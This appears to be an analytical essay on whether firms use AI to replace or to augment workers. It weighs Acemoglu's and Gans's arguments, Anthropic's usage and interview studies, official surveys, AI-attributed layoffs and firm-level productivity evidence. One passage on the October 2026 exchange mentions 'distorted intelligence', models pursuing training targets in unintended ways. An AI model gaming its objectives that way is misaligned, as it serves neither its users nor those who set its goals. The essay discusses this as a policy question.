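Another example is the AI search that the US patent office has added to the software examiners use to check whether an invention is new. Examiners used to search by keyword and could spend a day sifting thousands of documents for one application. The new tool finds documents similar to one the examiner has marked as relevant, even when the wording differs. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the AI features. Acemoglu and colleagues call it pro-worker only tentatively. If examiners use the time saved to make deeper comparisons, their expertise becomes more valuable, but if they only work faster, the office may need fewer of them.

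Both tools exist because somebody found them worth paying for under present incentives, so they are awkward evidence that the market undersupplies such tools. Undersupply would mean that many more tools would be worth their cost but nobody builds them, and a few successes cannot show that. Besides causes involving managers and developers, Acemoglu and colleagues mention that workers may resist tools that require them to learn new skills and change their habits.

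### The case that automation pays because AI is good at it

The simplest rival explanation is that firms automate with AI because it works, while pro-worker tools may be infeasible or less profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues list this possibility first among their own explanations, but say they doubt it is the whole story.

Gans made the opposing case in response to *Power and Progress*. Putting AI into a business usually means reorganising the work around it, which is expensive and slow, so a firm will only do it where the gain is large. On this view, so-so automation should be rare. Gans pointed to programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as 50 percent with GitHub's coding assistant, and to medical uses where AI reduces errors. These examples illustrate large gains well, but they are odd examples of automation, because the programmers were still doing the programming.

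Both sides cite radiology. AI experts predicted in the 2010s that hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists, but Acemoglu and Johnson observed that demand for them had grown since 2016. Gans took this as proof against one of the assumptions behind the book's pessimism, that employers rush to discard expertise for a short-term saving. In the July essay, Acemoglu wrote that radiologists have struggled to combine their own knowledge with AI tools and so get disappointing results. This weakens the fourth step of his argument, because if highly trained doctors find it hard to work with a machine, collaboration is not obviously the easy alternative to automation.

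Replacing the $36 worker can benefit the economy if AI is good enough. Suppose the machine costs $20 an hour instead of $33. The employer saves $16 and the worker loses $6 by moving to the $30 job, so the economy gains $10, compared with $5 from the augmenting tool. The pay premium leads firms into wasteful automation only when the machine costs more than the worker's next best wage, here between $30 and $36. A much cheaper machine is worth adopting even after counting the worker's loss, but the worker still loses $6.

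Acemoglu's case therefore depends heavily on the quality of the technology. He conceded that his 2024 forecast of small gains had missed "agentic AI", as Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’* reported in August 2026. As agents get better at whole tasks, less of the new automation will be so-so, and his argument will have to rest more on who bears the losses and whether new tasks appear for those workers.

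### Whether there is a market failure

Gans argued that the February paper gave no clear reason for its remedies. Economists wanted governments to act on fossil fuels because the price of coal left out the cost of pollution. Gans asked what the price of AI leaves out, and found that the paper briefly discussed incentives and then listed mostly unobjectionable policies that did not follow from that discussion.

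Pay premiums do answer that question. When a firm replaces the $36 worker with the $33 machine, it counts the worker's lost $6 as a saving, so its gain is larger than society's. Gans does not discuss this gap. His case against the other causes is stronger. Habit and existing product lines slow an industry down, but Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to correct some of this if pro-worker tools are more profitable. The AGI goal is a belief, and investors eventually lose money on it if it is mistaken. That leaves pay premiums as the paper's one specific market failure, and the evidence for it comes from earlier machines.

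Gans also objects that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and the paper's own evidence on ride-hailing shows how this affects wages. Ride-hailing apps let anyone with a car, a phone and a fairly clean record do work that once required knowing the streets and often holding a licence. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the US rose by around 60 percent, while their average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the newcomers vastly outnumber the drivers who lost out, but they still decline to call the technology pro-worker. Gans compares this reasoning to counting a monopoly's profits, since a protected trade can earn more in total than an open one. A test that marks down technology for letting more people into an occupation will often favour those already in it. That might be the right concern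 for an established driver, but it is a strange one for workers as a whole.

### The Economist, Jacobin and the October exchange

The dispute reached a wider public on August 17, 2026, when The Economist published an article on Acemoglu headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Much of it concerned his older research on colonial institutions. On AI, the magazine criticized his 2024 forecast as too low, as did Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. According to Ozturk, in *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, the magazine treated pro-worker AI as attractive but self-evident and attributed Acemoglu's worries about the direction of technology to pessimism.

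Acemoglu called the article a hit piece and wrote a letter, which The Economist printed. *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* (Yıldız, 2026) quotes him as replying that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, it was the magazine's criticism that was unconvincing. The article relied on unnamed economists who spoke freely over drinks. Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) recounts that Acemoglu asked whether the editors would print a letter reporting that, after a few drinks, most people tell him The Economist is no longer worth a subscription.

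Acemoglu's defenders mostly argued about his critics' motives. A reply from the opinion site Project Syndicate, reprinted by the Dhaka Courier, held that the magazine attacked his scholarship to weaken his influence over AI policy. Even if true, that has no bearing on whether his forecast was too low. Ozturk gave a better answer to the charge that Acemoglu was stating the obvious, arguing that even if everyone agrees AI should complement workers, someone still has to explain why corporate incentives so often favour automation. This is a fair point, but it assumes a tilt toward automation that Acemoglu and colleagues could support only with anecdotes.

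Alberto Garzón defended Acemoglu from the left in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), and conceded more than the other defenders did. He thinks Acemoglu's proposals are far too vague, a complaint The Economist also made. His defence is based on history, including the example of David Ricardo, a founder of economics. Ricardo at first shared the usual view that machines create enough new work to absorb the people they displace, but changed his mind in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that he learned what was happening in the cotton industry during his time in Parliament. Garzón cites their work to say that the real wages of handloom weavers fell by at least 25 percent. In the February paper, Acemoglu and colleagues put the fall in weavers' earnings at two-thirds.

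The weavers' case shows that economists can be badly wrong about how quickly displaced people recover. The weavers suffered because power looms were enormously productive and no new task was within their reach, so their case doesn't support the claim that firms choose automation when it is only slightly better.

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, which Gans (2026) collected with his own answers in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. In the first, Acemoglu asked whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", his term for models that pursue their training targets in ways nobody intended. Gans agreed with him that someone always chooses those targets, so the preferences of a few people in AI laboratories reach everyone who uses the product, sometimes unnoticed. They disagreed about the remedy. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe uses,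 but Gans replied that this would stop the experiments by which people find out what AI is good for, and leave any that remain to a few large organisations.

On his second question, about democracy, Acemoglu argued that if AI is half as important as its makers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He listed the usual replies: politics is too polarised, citizens understand too little, competition between laboratories and with China provides discipline, and today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found many of these replies unconvincing. Unlike the argument in the February paper, this one does not depend on a market failure. Voters could reasonably want more say over AI even if firms were choosing the most productive mix of automation and augmentation. But voters might not choose augmentation, since most of them are also customers who gain when a service gets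 cheaper.

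## Are firms using AI to replace workers or to help them?

Acemoglu and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that AI development leans towards replacing workers. It is easier to observe how companies use AI after they buy it. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic can see how customers use its product, but it also has a commercial interest in how the results look.

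### Usage logs

Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of anonymised conversations with Claude. Claude itself matches each conversation to a task from O*NET, and then to one of five ways of working.

Two of the five conversation types count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude finishes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user sends the result back for changes. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The other three types count as augmentation: the user asks for an explanation, asks Claude to check the user's own work, or develops a piece of work with Claude over several rounds. A feedback loop is hard to tell apart from several rounds of joint work, so the totals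 depend partly on how the classifier separates them.

The January 2026 edition, which Anthropic (2026) based on conversations from November 2025, put augmentation slightly ahead on Claude.ai, the chat product.

| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive conversations (part of automation) | 27% | 39% | 32% |

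Automation overtook augmentation in August, apparently because people were learning to hand over whole tasks, but much of the rise had reversed three months later. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude. It still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation. If a few product changes can move the measure by five points in a quarter, a small shift between editions is weak evidence about the labour market.

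Business traffic looks very different. Companies can connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so no one has to type requests into a chat window. About 75 percent of that traffic was automated in the January edition, compared with 77 percent in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) linked the September figure to the risk that AI will upend livelihoods. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) went further, reporting that three quarters of companies used Claude for "full task delegation".

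The 77 percent is a share of usage, not of companies. Suppose one company's software sends 770 automated requests a day, and 23 other companies each send ten requests a day with a person closely involved. Then 77 percent of usage is automated, but only one of the 24 companies automates its requests.

API traffic also looks automated almost by definition, since a program sends the requests. In logs like Anthropic's, even Schneider Electric's maintenance assistant would probably count as directive, because the engineer corrects its drafts in another program. The logs also can't show whether an employee used to do the task or nobody did. They are better at showing which tasks are moving to AI. Office and administrative work made up 13 percent of API records in November 2025, up three points from August. Anthropic sees this as a sign that businesses are automating back-office routines such as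 email, document processing and scheduling.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported a slight further shift towards augmentation. It also found that long-time users were more likely to iterate with Claude and less likely to give it full autonomy.

### Delegating a task and keeping the job

When someone delegates a task in a conversation with an AI, that task is automated, but the AI can still augment the person. A lawyer who has Claude translate a letter, for example, has more time for the case. Whether the lawyer gains depends on what work remains in the job and whether clients want more of it.

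Programming is one example of how people and AI can divide work. Anthropic studied sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that people made about 70 percent of planning decisions but only 20 percent of execution decisions. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions, such as reading files and editing code. By the usual definitions, the agent has automated writing code, but the programmer still decides what to build and can build more.

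The January edition calculates what would remain of particular jobs if Claude took over every task that people already bring to it. Travel agents would no longer plan complicated trips but would still buy tickets and collect payments. Property managers would no longer do the bookkeeping but would still negotiate contracts. The remaining work would require less expertise for travel agents and more for property managers, much as earlier software changed the work of inventory clerks and accounting clerks, respectively. The calculation assumes that people do none of a task once Claude can help with it, which is too strong, but it shows why the share of automated conversations is a poor guide to who benefits.

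Workers tend to describe their use of AI as collaborative. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals, 65 percent described AI's role as augmentation and 35 percent as automation. The Decoder pointed out that this differs from the near-even split in the usage logs. Both could be right, because a person who delegates five small tasks in a day and makes all the important decisions would reasonably call that augmentation, while a classifier that labels each conversation separately would count five automated tasks.

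By June 2026, conversations were becoming a less useful unit for measuring automation and augmentation. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A writer could therefore be counted under automation instead of augmentation after switching products. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than other conversations. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks.

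For the June edition, Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's Claude usage to their survey answers. Those who used Claude in the most automated way expected it to take over more of their tasks within a year. They were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Of all respondents, 57 percent felt AI had made their skills more valuable, and that share rose with automated use.

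This finding counts against the view that delegating work to a machine makes the delegator dispensable. But it reflects respondents' hopes, and hopeful people may delegate more in the first place. Anthropic found that early adopters did not explain the pattern, though it could not rule out other kinds of self-selection. The respondents were also unrepresentative of American workers, since about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of the workforce.

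Only 10 percent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 percent.

### Interviews at 58 companies

Learning what happens to the colleagues of people who use AI requires asking their employers. Anthropic's *Working with AI*, by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (November 23, 2026), reports on 66 interviews with people at 58 American companies that use Claude. The companies included law firms, hedge funds, truckers, publishers, century-old manufacturers and start-ups built around AI.

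Among the uses of AI where interviewees described a clear gain, 55 percent increased the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent benefited employees directly, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). Nearly all of the direct benefits to employees were relief from tedious work. Only 1 percent of the uses gave anybody more time off.

Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that about half of the output gains came from doing existing work faster or doing more of it. The rest came from better products and services, or entirely new ones. Some employees with no programming background had built their own software. A former airport operations manager made a vehicle-tracking program, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant made one that monitors filtration. Because this work is new to the people doing it, it is the study's strongest evidence for augmentation.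 But of the roughly 100 pieces of AI-built software that the researchers could categorise, 80 percent automated something people had been doing by hand.

About two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating jobs and dismissing the people who held them. Another five had dismissed employees who refused to use AI. Neely (2026) adds in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reduction in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies were hiring more because of AI, mainly to roll out the tools.

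Gains in output and weaker hiring often come from the same change. Suppose a company checks 1,000 documents a month with ten reviewers and expects 2,000 a month next year. Without AI, it would recruit ten more people. If AI doubles each reviewer's speed, it recruits nobody. Its managers can truthfully tell an interviewer that AI raised output, that no one lost a job and that they are hiring less.

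One company in the study tried to do almost exactly this. It introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules, hoping to double its reviewers' speed, and it cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. The agent worked, but while some reviewers finished a review in two minutes, others still took more than ten. Managers found it hard to persuade people to accept twice the workload and considered handing out gift cards.

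Employees had good reasons to hold back. Automating an expert's work usually requires the expert to write the instructions and judge the results, and one interviewee compared helping with such a project to building your own coffin. A paralegal whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners at the firm refused to share the method. An executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them so they could walk their dogs. If workers hide the time they save, companies will underestimate what AI does, and the true share of uses that benefit employees is probably higher than 7 percent.

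Outside suppliers lost work sooner than employees did. Nine companies had cut contracts for software development, customer service, legal work and similar services, many of them overseas. Counts of American layoffs don't include these cuts. One financial company dropped more than 100 offshore data and development contractors. An executive at another had dismissed a foreign design firm because AI was faster, better and cheaper.

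The interviews also describe a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases with AI's help. An executive working out a query with Claude over several rounds would appear in usage logs as augmentation, even though the AI's help replaces a junior analyst. Neely worries about what the company will lose in the long run, since junior analysts learn to question results by writing and defending queries. A law firm in the study had already faced this problem when its junior lawyers stopped writing some first drafts, so it had them review the AI's drafts with senior lawyers.

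The uses that interviewees valued most tended to involve reorganising jobs. Some companies merged several roles, so that one person could take a product from design to testing, or handle a customer from first contact to after-sales service. A construction company had an AI agent collect the daily progress reports that a project manager used to gather by phoning each site every morning. The manager now spends that time talking to clients about the projects' problems. Automating this task augmented the manager because the company chose to use the freed time that way.

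Other companies used AI to monitor workers more closely. Some supervisors began the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and errors, and could immediately ask why someone had slowed down during a particular hour.

The study is good evidence of how companies adapt, but not of how common each adaptation is. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, chosen for variety. A firm that tried Claude, found it useless and cancelled would not be among them, so the sample probably overstates how much AI reduces hiring in American business generally. Dismissals could be understated, since managers may prefer not to discuss them with a supplier, even anonymously. The "two thirds" figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't show how many jobs were involved. Managers can also only guess how many people they would have hired without AI, so nobody can check the estimate from six start-ups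 that they would need four times as many staff on average.

The finding has some support elsewhere. The finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that Anthropic itself has been recruiting a smaller share of junior technical staff.

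### Official surveys

Unlike a vendor surveying its own customers, government statisticians can sample all businesses. In the winter of 2023–24, the US Census Bureau added questions on AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Of the firms that used AI, 27 percent reported using it for tasks that employees had previously done, but few reported that it had reduced their headcount. Only about 5 percent of firms used AI at the time, so roughly 1.5 percent of American businesses were using it to take over employees' tasks.

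These figures make it hard to argue that most early adopters bought AI to replace staff. But they predate capable AI agents, and the question was too crude to distinguish a bakery that lets AI write its advertisements from a bank that lets it answer most customer calls. Each also counts as one firm, whatever its size.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. It asks businesses what they use AI for, such as marketing, accounting or production, but not whether employees used to do that work, so its figures don't show whether AI is replacing workers.

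### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons American employers give for announced job cuts. In 2025, employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 of about 1.2 million announced cuts, a little under 5 percent.

The count relies on the reasons employers give for job cuts, and employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. Investors may see replacing workers with AI as a sign of progress and hiring too many people as a sign of poor management. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, its message to staff emphasized how transformative AI was. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for the moment, and attributed them to the company's culture. In February 2026 the payments company Block said it would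 cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs because AI tools let smaller teams do more. But Block had roughly tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2022, so it would have had a reason to shrink even without AI.

In March 2025, New York State began asking employers who file a legal notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. In the months that followed, no employer said it was. Companies may be more careful about blaming automation in a legal filing than in a press release, or they may prefer not to invite questions from officials.

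Some companies' claims that AI led to job cuts are more convincing because the tool does the kind of work that was cut. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company reduce its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents, so he was also promoting a product, but such agents clearly do customer-support work.

Customer service has also produced the best-known reversals. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service. Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that a voice bot would let it cut 45 jobs. The union objected that calls were increasing, and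 in August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. Both companies overestimated the technology available at the time. These cases show that managers can automate too early, as Acemoglu fears, but can also notice and change course. They are weak evidence about what the much better AI agents of late 2026 can do.

Layoff announcements don't capture hiring freezes, the most common effect in Anthropic's interviews. Neely points out that a freeze needs no announcement or consultation, and that nobody is in a position to object. Even if some employers wrongly blame AI for layoffs, the number of layoffs attributed to AI could therefore understate how much work employers have stopped paying people to do.

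### Which way deployment leans

The evidence supports Acemoglu's claim more strongly for tasks than for workers. Companies hand many tasks to AI, especially when their own software calls the model, and they rarely use it to make work better for employees. But most of the gains that interviewees described came from producing more. Augmentation can also reduce headcount, so weaker hiring does not show that a company chose automation.

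The pattern of cuts also fits badly with the best-supported part of Acemoglu's explanation. If employers used AI mainly to recover pay premiums, they would first cut well-paid employees with bargaining power. The companies Anthropic interviewed instead cut overseas contractors and unfilled posts, which were the easiest to cut but offered little premium to recover.

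## Do firms that adopt AI become more productive?

Firms that use AI tend to be more productive than firms that don't, but they were often ahead before they started. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) finds that British firms with higher output per worker, more employees and better pay are more likely to use AI. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) finds that Italian adopters tend to be larger and more knowledge-intensive, with higher labour costs. Simply comparing users with non-users therefore overstates the effect of AI, because it includes advantages that came from good managers, skilled staff or rich customers.

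### Separating AI from the adopters' head start

Researchers mostly deal with this problem by combining difference-in-differences with matching. Suppose ten electrical firms start using AI software, and a researcher records their value added per hour before they start and a year later.

| | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten adopters | $70 | $74 | +$4.00 |
| All other electrical firms | $60 | $62 | +$2.00 |
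| Ten similar firms without AI | $70 | $73.50 | +$3.50 |

Comparing AI adopters with all other firms after a year gives a productivity gap of $12 an hour, or 19 percent. Difference-in-differences compares changes in productivity instead of levels. Adopters gained $4 and the others gained $2, so the estimate falls to $2, or about 3 percent. But adopters may already have been growing faster. Matching pairs each adopter with a non-adopter in the same trade that had similar size, profits and past growth. Adopters gained only 50 cents more than their matches, or 0.7 percent.

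The calculation assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers check this by looking at whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but they can't check for events that nobody recorded. If a firm gets a new owner who buys AI software, replaces the vans and drops the worst customers in the same year, all of the improvement will look like the effect of AI.

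Some studies try to account for differences between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't. Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, predicted each European firm's use of AI from the adoption rate of similar American firms. A European firm's manager can't have caused American firms to adopt AI, so this method removes the manager's influence from the estimate. The estimate could still be biased if the types of business that adopted AI early in America are thriving in Europe for unrelated reasons. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used Danish payroll records to compare each firm's employment with the path it was already following.

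The most reliable way to test whether AI makes firms more productive would be to choose at random which firms get it. Researchers have done this with individual workers and found large gains on single tasks, but companies rarely allow experiments on the whole business.

### What executives report

A survey can ask executives to estimate how their firm differs from what it would have been without AI. The broadest such survey is by Yotzov and colleagues, who last revised their paper in March 2026. Between November 2025 and January 2026, teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked almost 6,000 senior executives the same questions.

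| | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no productivity effect over the past three years | Productivity gain expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

Averaged over all firms, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent in three years. That figure depends on how the researchers turned firms' answers into numbers. They counted a "small" effect, meaning under 5 percent, as 2.5 percent, and a "large" one as 7.5 percent. A firm that had gained 0.5 percent had to choose between "no impact" and "small," which counted as five times its actual gain. Only 11 percent of firms reported any effect, and their average gain works out to about 2.6 percent.

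About nine in ten executives also reported no effect on employment. For the next three years, they predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent and raise output by 0.8 percent. So they expected a little over half of the productivity gain to come from extra output and the rest from having fewer staff. Even so, 60 percent of all firms expected no effect on productivity. American executives expected a 1.2 percent cut in employment and British executives 1.4 percent. A subsample of the British firms that expected cuts said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, much as Anthropic's interviewees described.

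About 3,000 American workers who answered the same questions in December 2025 disagreed with the executives. On average, they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent. They used AI for 1.8 hours a week, compared with 1.7 for American executives, so familiarity with the tools alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The executives' forecast is the better guide to hiring plans because executives decide how many people to hire.

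Yotzov and colleagues defend their respondents' reliability by showing that executives' forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment have closely matched what happened a year later. This suggests that executives know their businesses well, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge AI's effects, because nobody can check a guess at what would have happened without AI.

British firms have since roughly doubled their estimate of AI's productivity gain in under a year. The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that firms in its panel, the one used in the four-country survey, put the gain at about 0.5 percent over the past three years, up from between 0.24 and 0.29 percent the previous winter. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, gives the example of a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago and now handles about one more because of AI. The gain is still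 growing more slowly than the panel's forecast of 1.9 percent over three years would require, which is more than 0.6 points a year. The forecast could still come true if gains keep accelerating.

### The gains executives see and the gains in revenue

American finance chiefs are more positive, though their answers depend on how researchers ask the question. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives, most of them chief financial officers, around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The March 2026 version of the paper covers nearly 750 people, and the May version covers 734.

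They measured productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. If AI raised revenue by 1 percent and cut employment by 0.5 percent, the implied gain in revenue per worker is about 1.5 percent.

| Average gain in labour productivity attributed to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
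|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Executives thus perceived three times as much improvement in 2025 as their own revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is that staff get faster before the extra sales come. They point out that in all four broad sectors they studied, the gain reported for 2025 is close to the gain implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that they expect the extra sales to come. Revenue per worker can also understate real improvements, because if AI lets staff do more work and competition then pushes prices down, output per worker rises but revenue per worker may not.

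Estimates of the productivity gain seem to depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In the same months, American executives in the four-country survey put the gain at under 0.3 percent over three years, while the finance chiefs put it at 1.8 percent for 2025 alone. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the volume of sales per employee, which is closer to Baslandze and colleagues' implied measure than to their direct one. When executives hear "output per worker", they may think of how quickly someone drafts a report. If so, the 1.8 percent would mostly reflect time saved on tasks, and the lower figures would be better estimates of what firms have earned from AI.

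The average gains also came from a minority of firms. On the implied measure, at least three quarters of the firms had no gain in 2025, while the top tenth gained 3 percent or more. Baslandze and colleagues report a response rate of 24 percent for their whole panel, or 45 percent for its recently active members, and executives who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to respond.

Most firms had not invested much. The median large firm (at least 500 employees) expected to spend about $260 per worker on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm about $360. A firm with the sample's median revenue ($46 million) and headcount (118) takes in about $390,000 per worker, so even $360 is less than a tenth of 1 percent of revenue. A tiny gain would pay for that, but spending so little seems unlikely to transform a company.

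Most of the money went on subscriptions, services and training, especially at smaller firms. This helps explain why extra capital accounted for only about 15 percent of the expected gain in revenue per worker. The other 85 percent is what Baslandze and colleagues call revenue-based total factor productivity. It is a looser measure than the TFP of the electrical firm in the first section, because it is based on revenue without deducting what the firm buys from suppliers. It can rise because a firm becomes more efficient or because it raises its prices.

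### Where finance chiefs think the gains come from

In the March version of Baslandze and colleagues' paper, finance chiefs rated production efficiency as their most important reason for investing in AI, with an average score of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reducing labour costs averaged 2.0.

The motives linked to larger gains were different. Firms that rated developing new or better products as very important had implied gains about 0.8 points higher in 2025 than other firms in their sector, and they expected gains 1.2 points higher in 2026. The differences were almost the same for reaching and serving customers. Production efficiency was not linked to larger gains in 2025 but was linked to larger expected gains in 2026. Cutting labour costs had no clear link with gains in either year.

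This fits Acemoglu's view that replacing staff is a poor way to raise productivity. However, the measure favours that result, because it captures revenue from new customers but not the time saved when a firm speeds up its back office without cutting staff. Firms' motives for adopting AI also explain only a small part of why some gained more than others.

Large firms' expectations implied a productivity gain of 2.4 percent from AI in 2026, and smaller firms' expectations implied 1.6 percent. Large firms expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7 percent, which would account for about 0.7 points of their gain. Smaller firms expected to employ slightly more people and to get their whole gain from extra revenue.

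### What counts as adopting AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, as do definitions of use. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services, and about 10 percent said yes in late 2025. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the figure rose to about 18 percent when the Bureau broadened the question to any business function. Yotzov and colleagues, who count any of several technologies including robotics and machine learning, put US adoption at 78 percent.

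Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that measures of firms' AI activity capture different things and can therefore lead to different conclusions. Some measures track the invention of AI, while others track its use. They also differ in whether they capture firms that build their own systems or firms that buy from a supplier, and in whether they record what a firm did or what investors believe about it.

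Suppose the electrical firm uses a free chatbot to write its quotes. Yotzov and colleagues would count it as an AI user. Baslandze and colleagues would count it as not having invested in AI, though they would still ask how AI had affected it. A researcher who looked for employees with AI skills would find none and might treat the firm as a non-user in the comparison group. If the chatbot had raised the firm's productivity, that researcher would then underestimate AI's effect.

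Studies that use older definitions of AI can also group very different technologies together. A warehouse that installed image recognition in 2017 and a law firm that bought chatbot subscriptions in 2025 may both count as adopters. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) finds that adoption patterns differ between generative AI and AI in general, and that it matters whether firms develop the technology themselves or buy it.

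### What company accounts show

Some studies link AI adoption to firms' accounts instead of relying on executives' guesses. Among the European ones, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate the largest gain. Using data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the US, they found that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4 percent on average. Employment did not fall, and workers at the adopting firms earned higher wages. They attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker, so total factor productivity will have risen by less than 4 percent.

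American finance chiefs attributed only 15 percent of their gains to extra capital. Both findings could be right, because a firm that rents AI by the month has an expense, while a firm that builds its own data systems adds to its capital.

The Irish evidence is less encouraging. Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, followed firms from 2013 to 2024, matched AI adopters with similar non-adopters, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect separately for each year after adoption. On average, the gains were small, delayed and temporary. They were larger, faster and longer-lasting at firms that used AI for marketing, business administration or computer security, and at firms whose software automated workflows or helped with decisions. Workflow automation includes robotic process automation, which copies the clicks and keystrokes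 of routine office work. These results show that automation can raise productivity, whether or not it reduces clerical jobs.

In Italy, about 10 percent of firms used AI in 2024. Ropele and Tagliabracci compared changes at adopters with changes at other firms and found that AI raised labour productivity and profitability and shifted employment towards higher-skilled occupations.

#### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

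Company accounts through the end of 2025 make it possible to compare adopters before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, identified adopters from earnings calls, in which a listed company's managers talk with stock-market analysts each quarter. They searched about 340,000 transcripts for AI terms and used a language model to judge whether each passage described AI the company was using or investing in. For example, a freight company's description of new AI models for routing its trucks counted, but a remark that AI is on everyone's mind did not. The model's judgments matched those of human readers on 87 percent of a test sample.

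A company counted as an adopter once two calls in a row contained such a passage. Before adopting, these companies had headcounts about half a standard deviation higher than the rest. Rice and Guerrini paired 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never met the test. This pairing removed nearly all of the difference in headcount. They then compared how the two companies in each pair grew over the three years after adoption.

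| Change in annual growth after adoption, in percentage points | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.75 | +0.7 (could be zero) |
| Employment | −0.3 (could be zero) | −0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |

Before ChatGPT's release, productivity grew more slowly at firms that adopted AI than at similar companies, but afterwards it appears to have grown faster. Rice and Guerrini interpret this as an early period of costly investment, after which generative AI started to replace labour.

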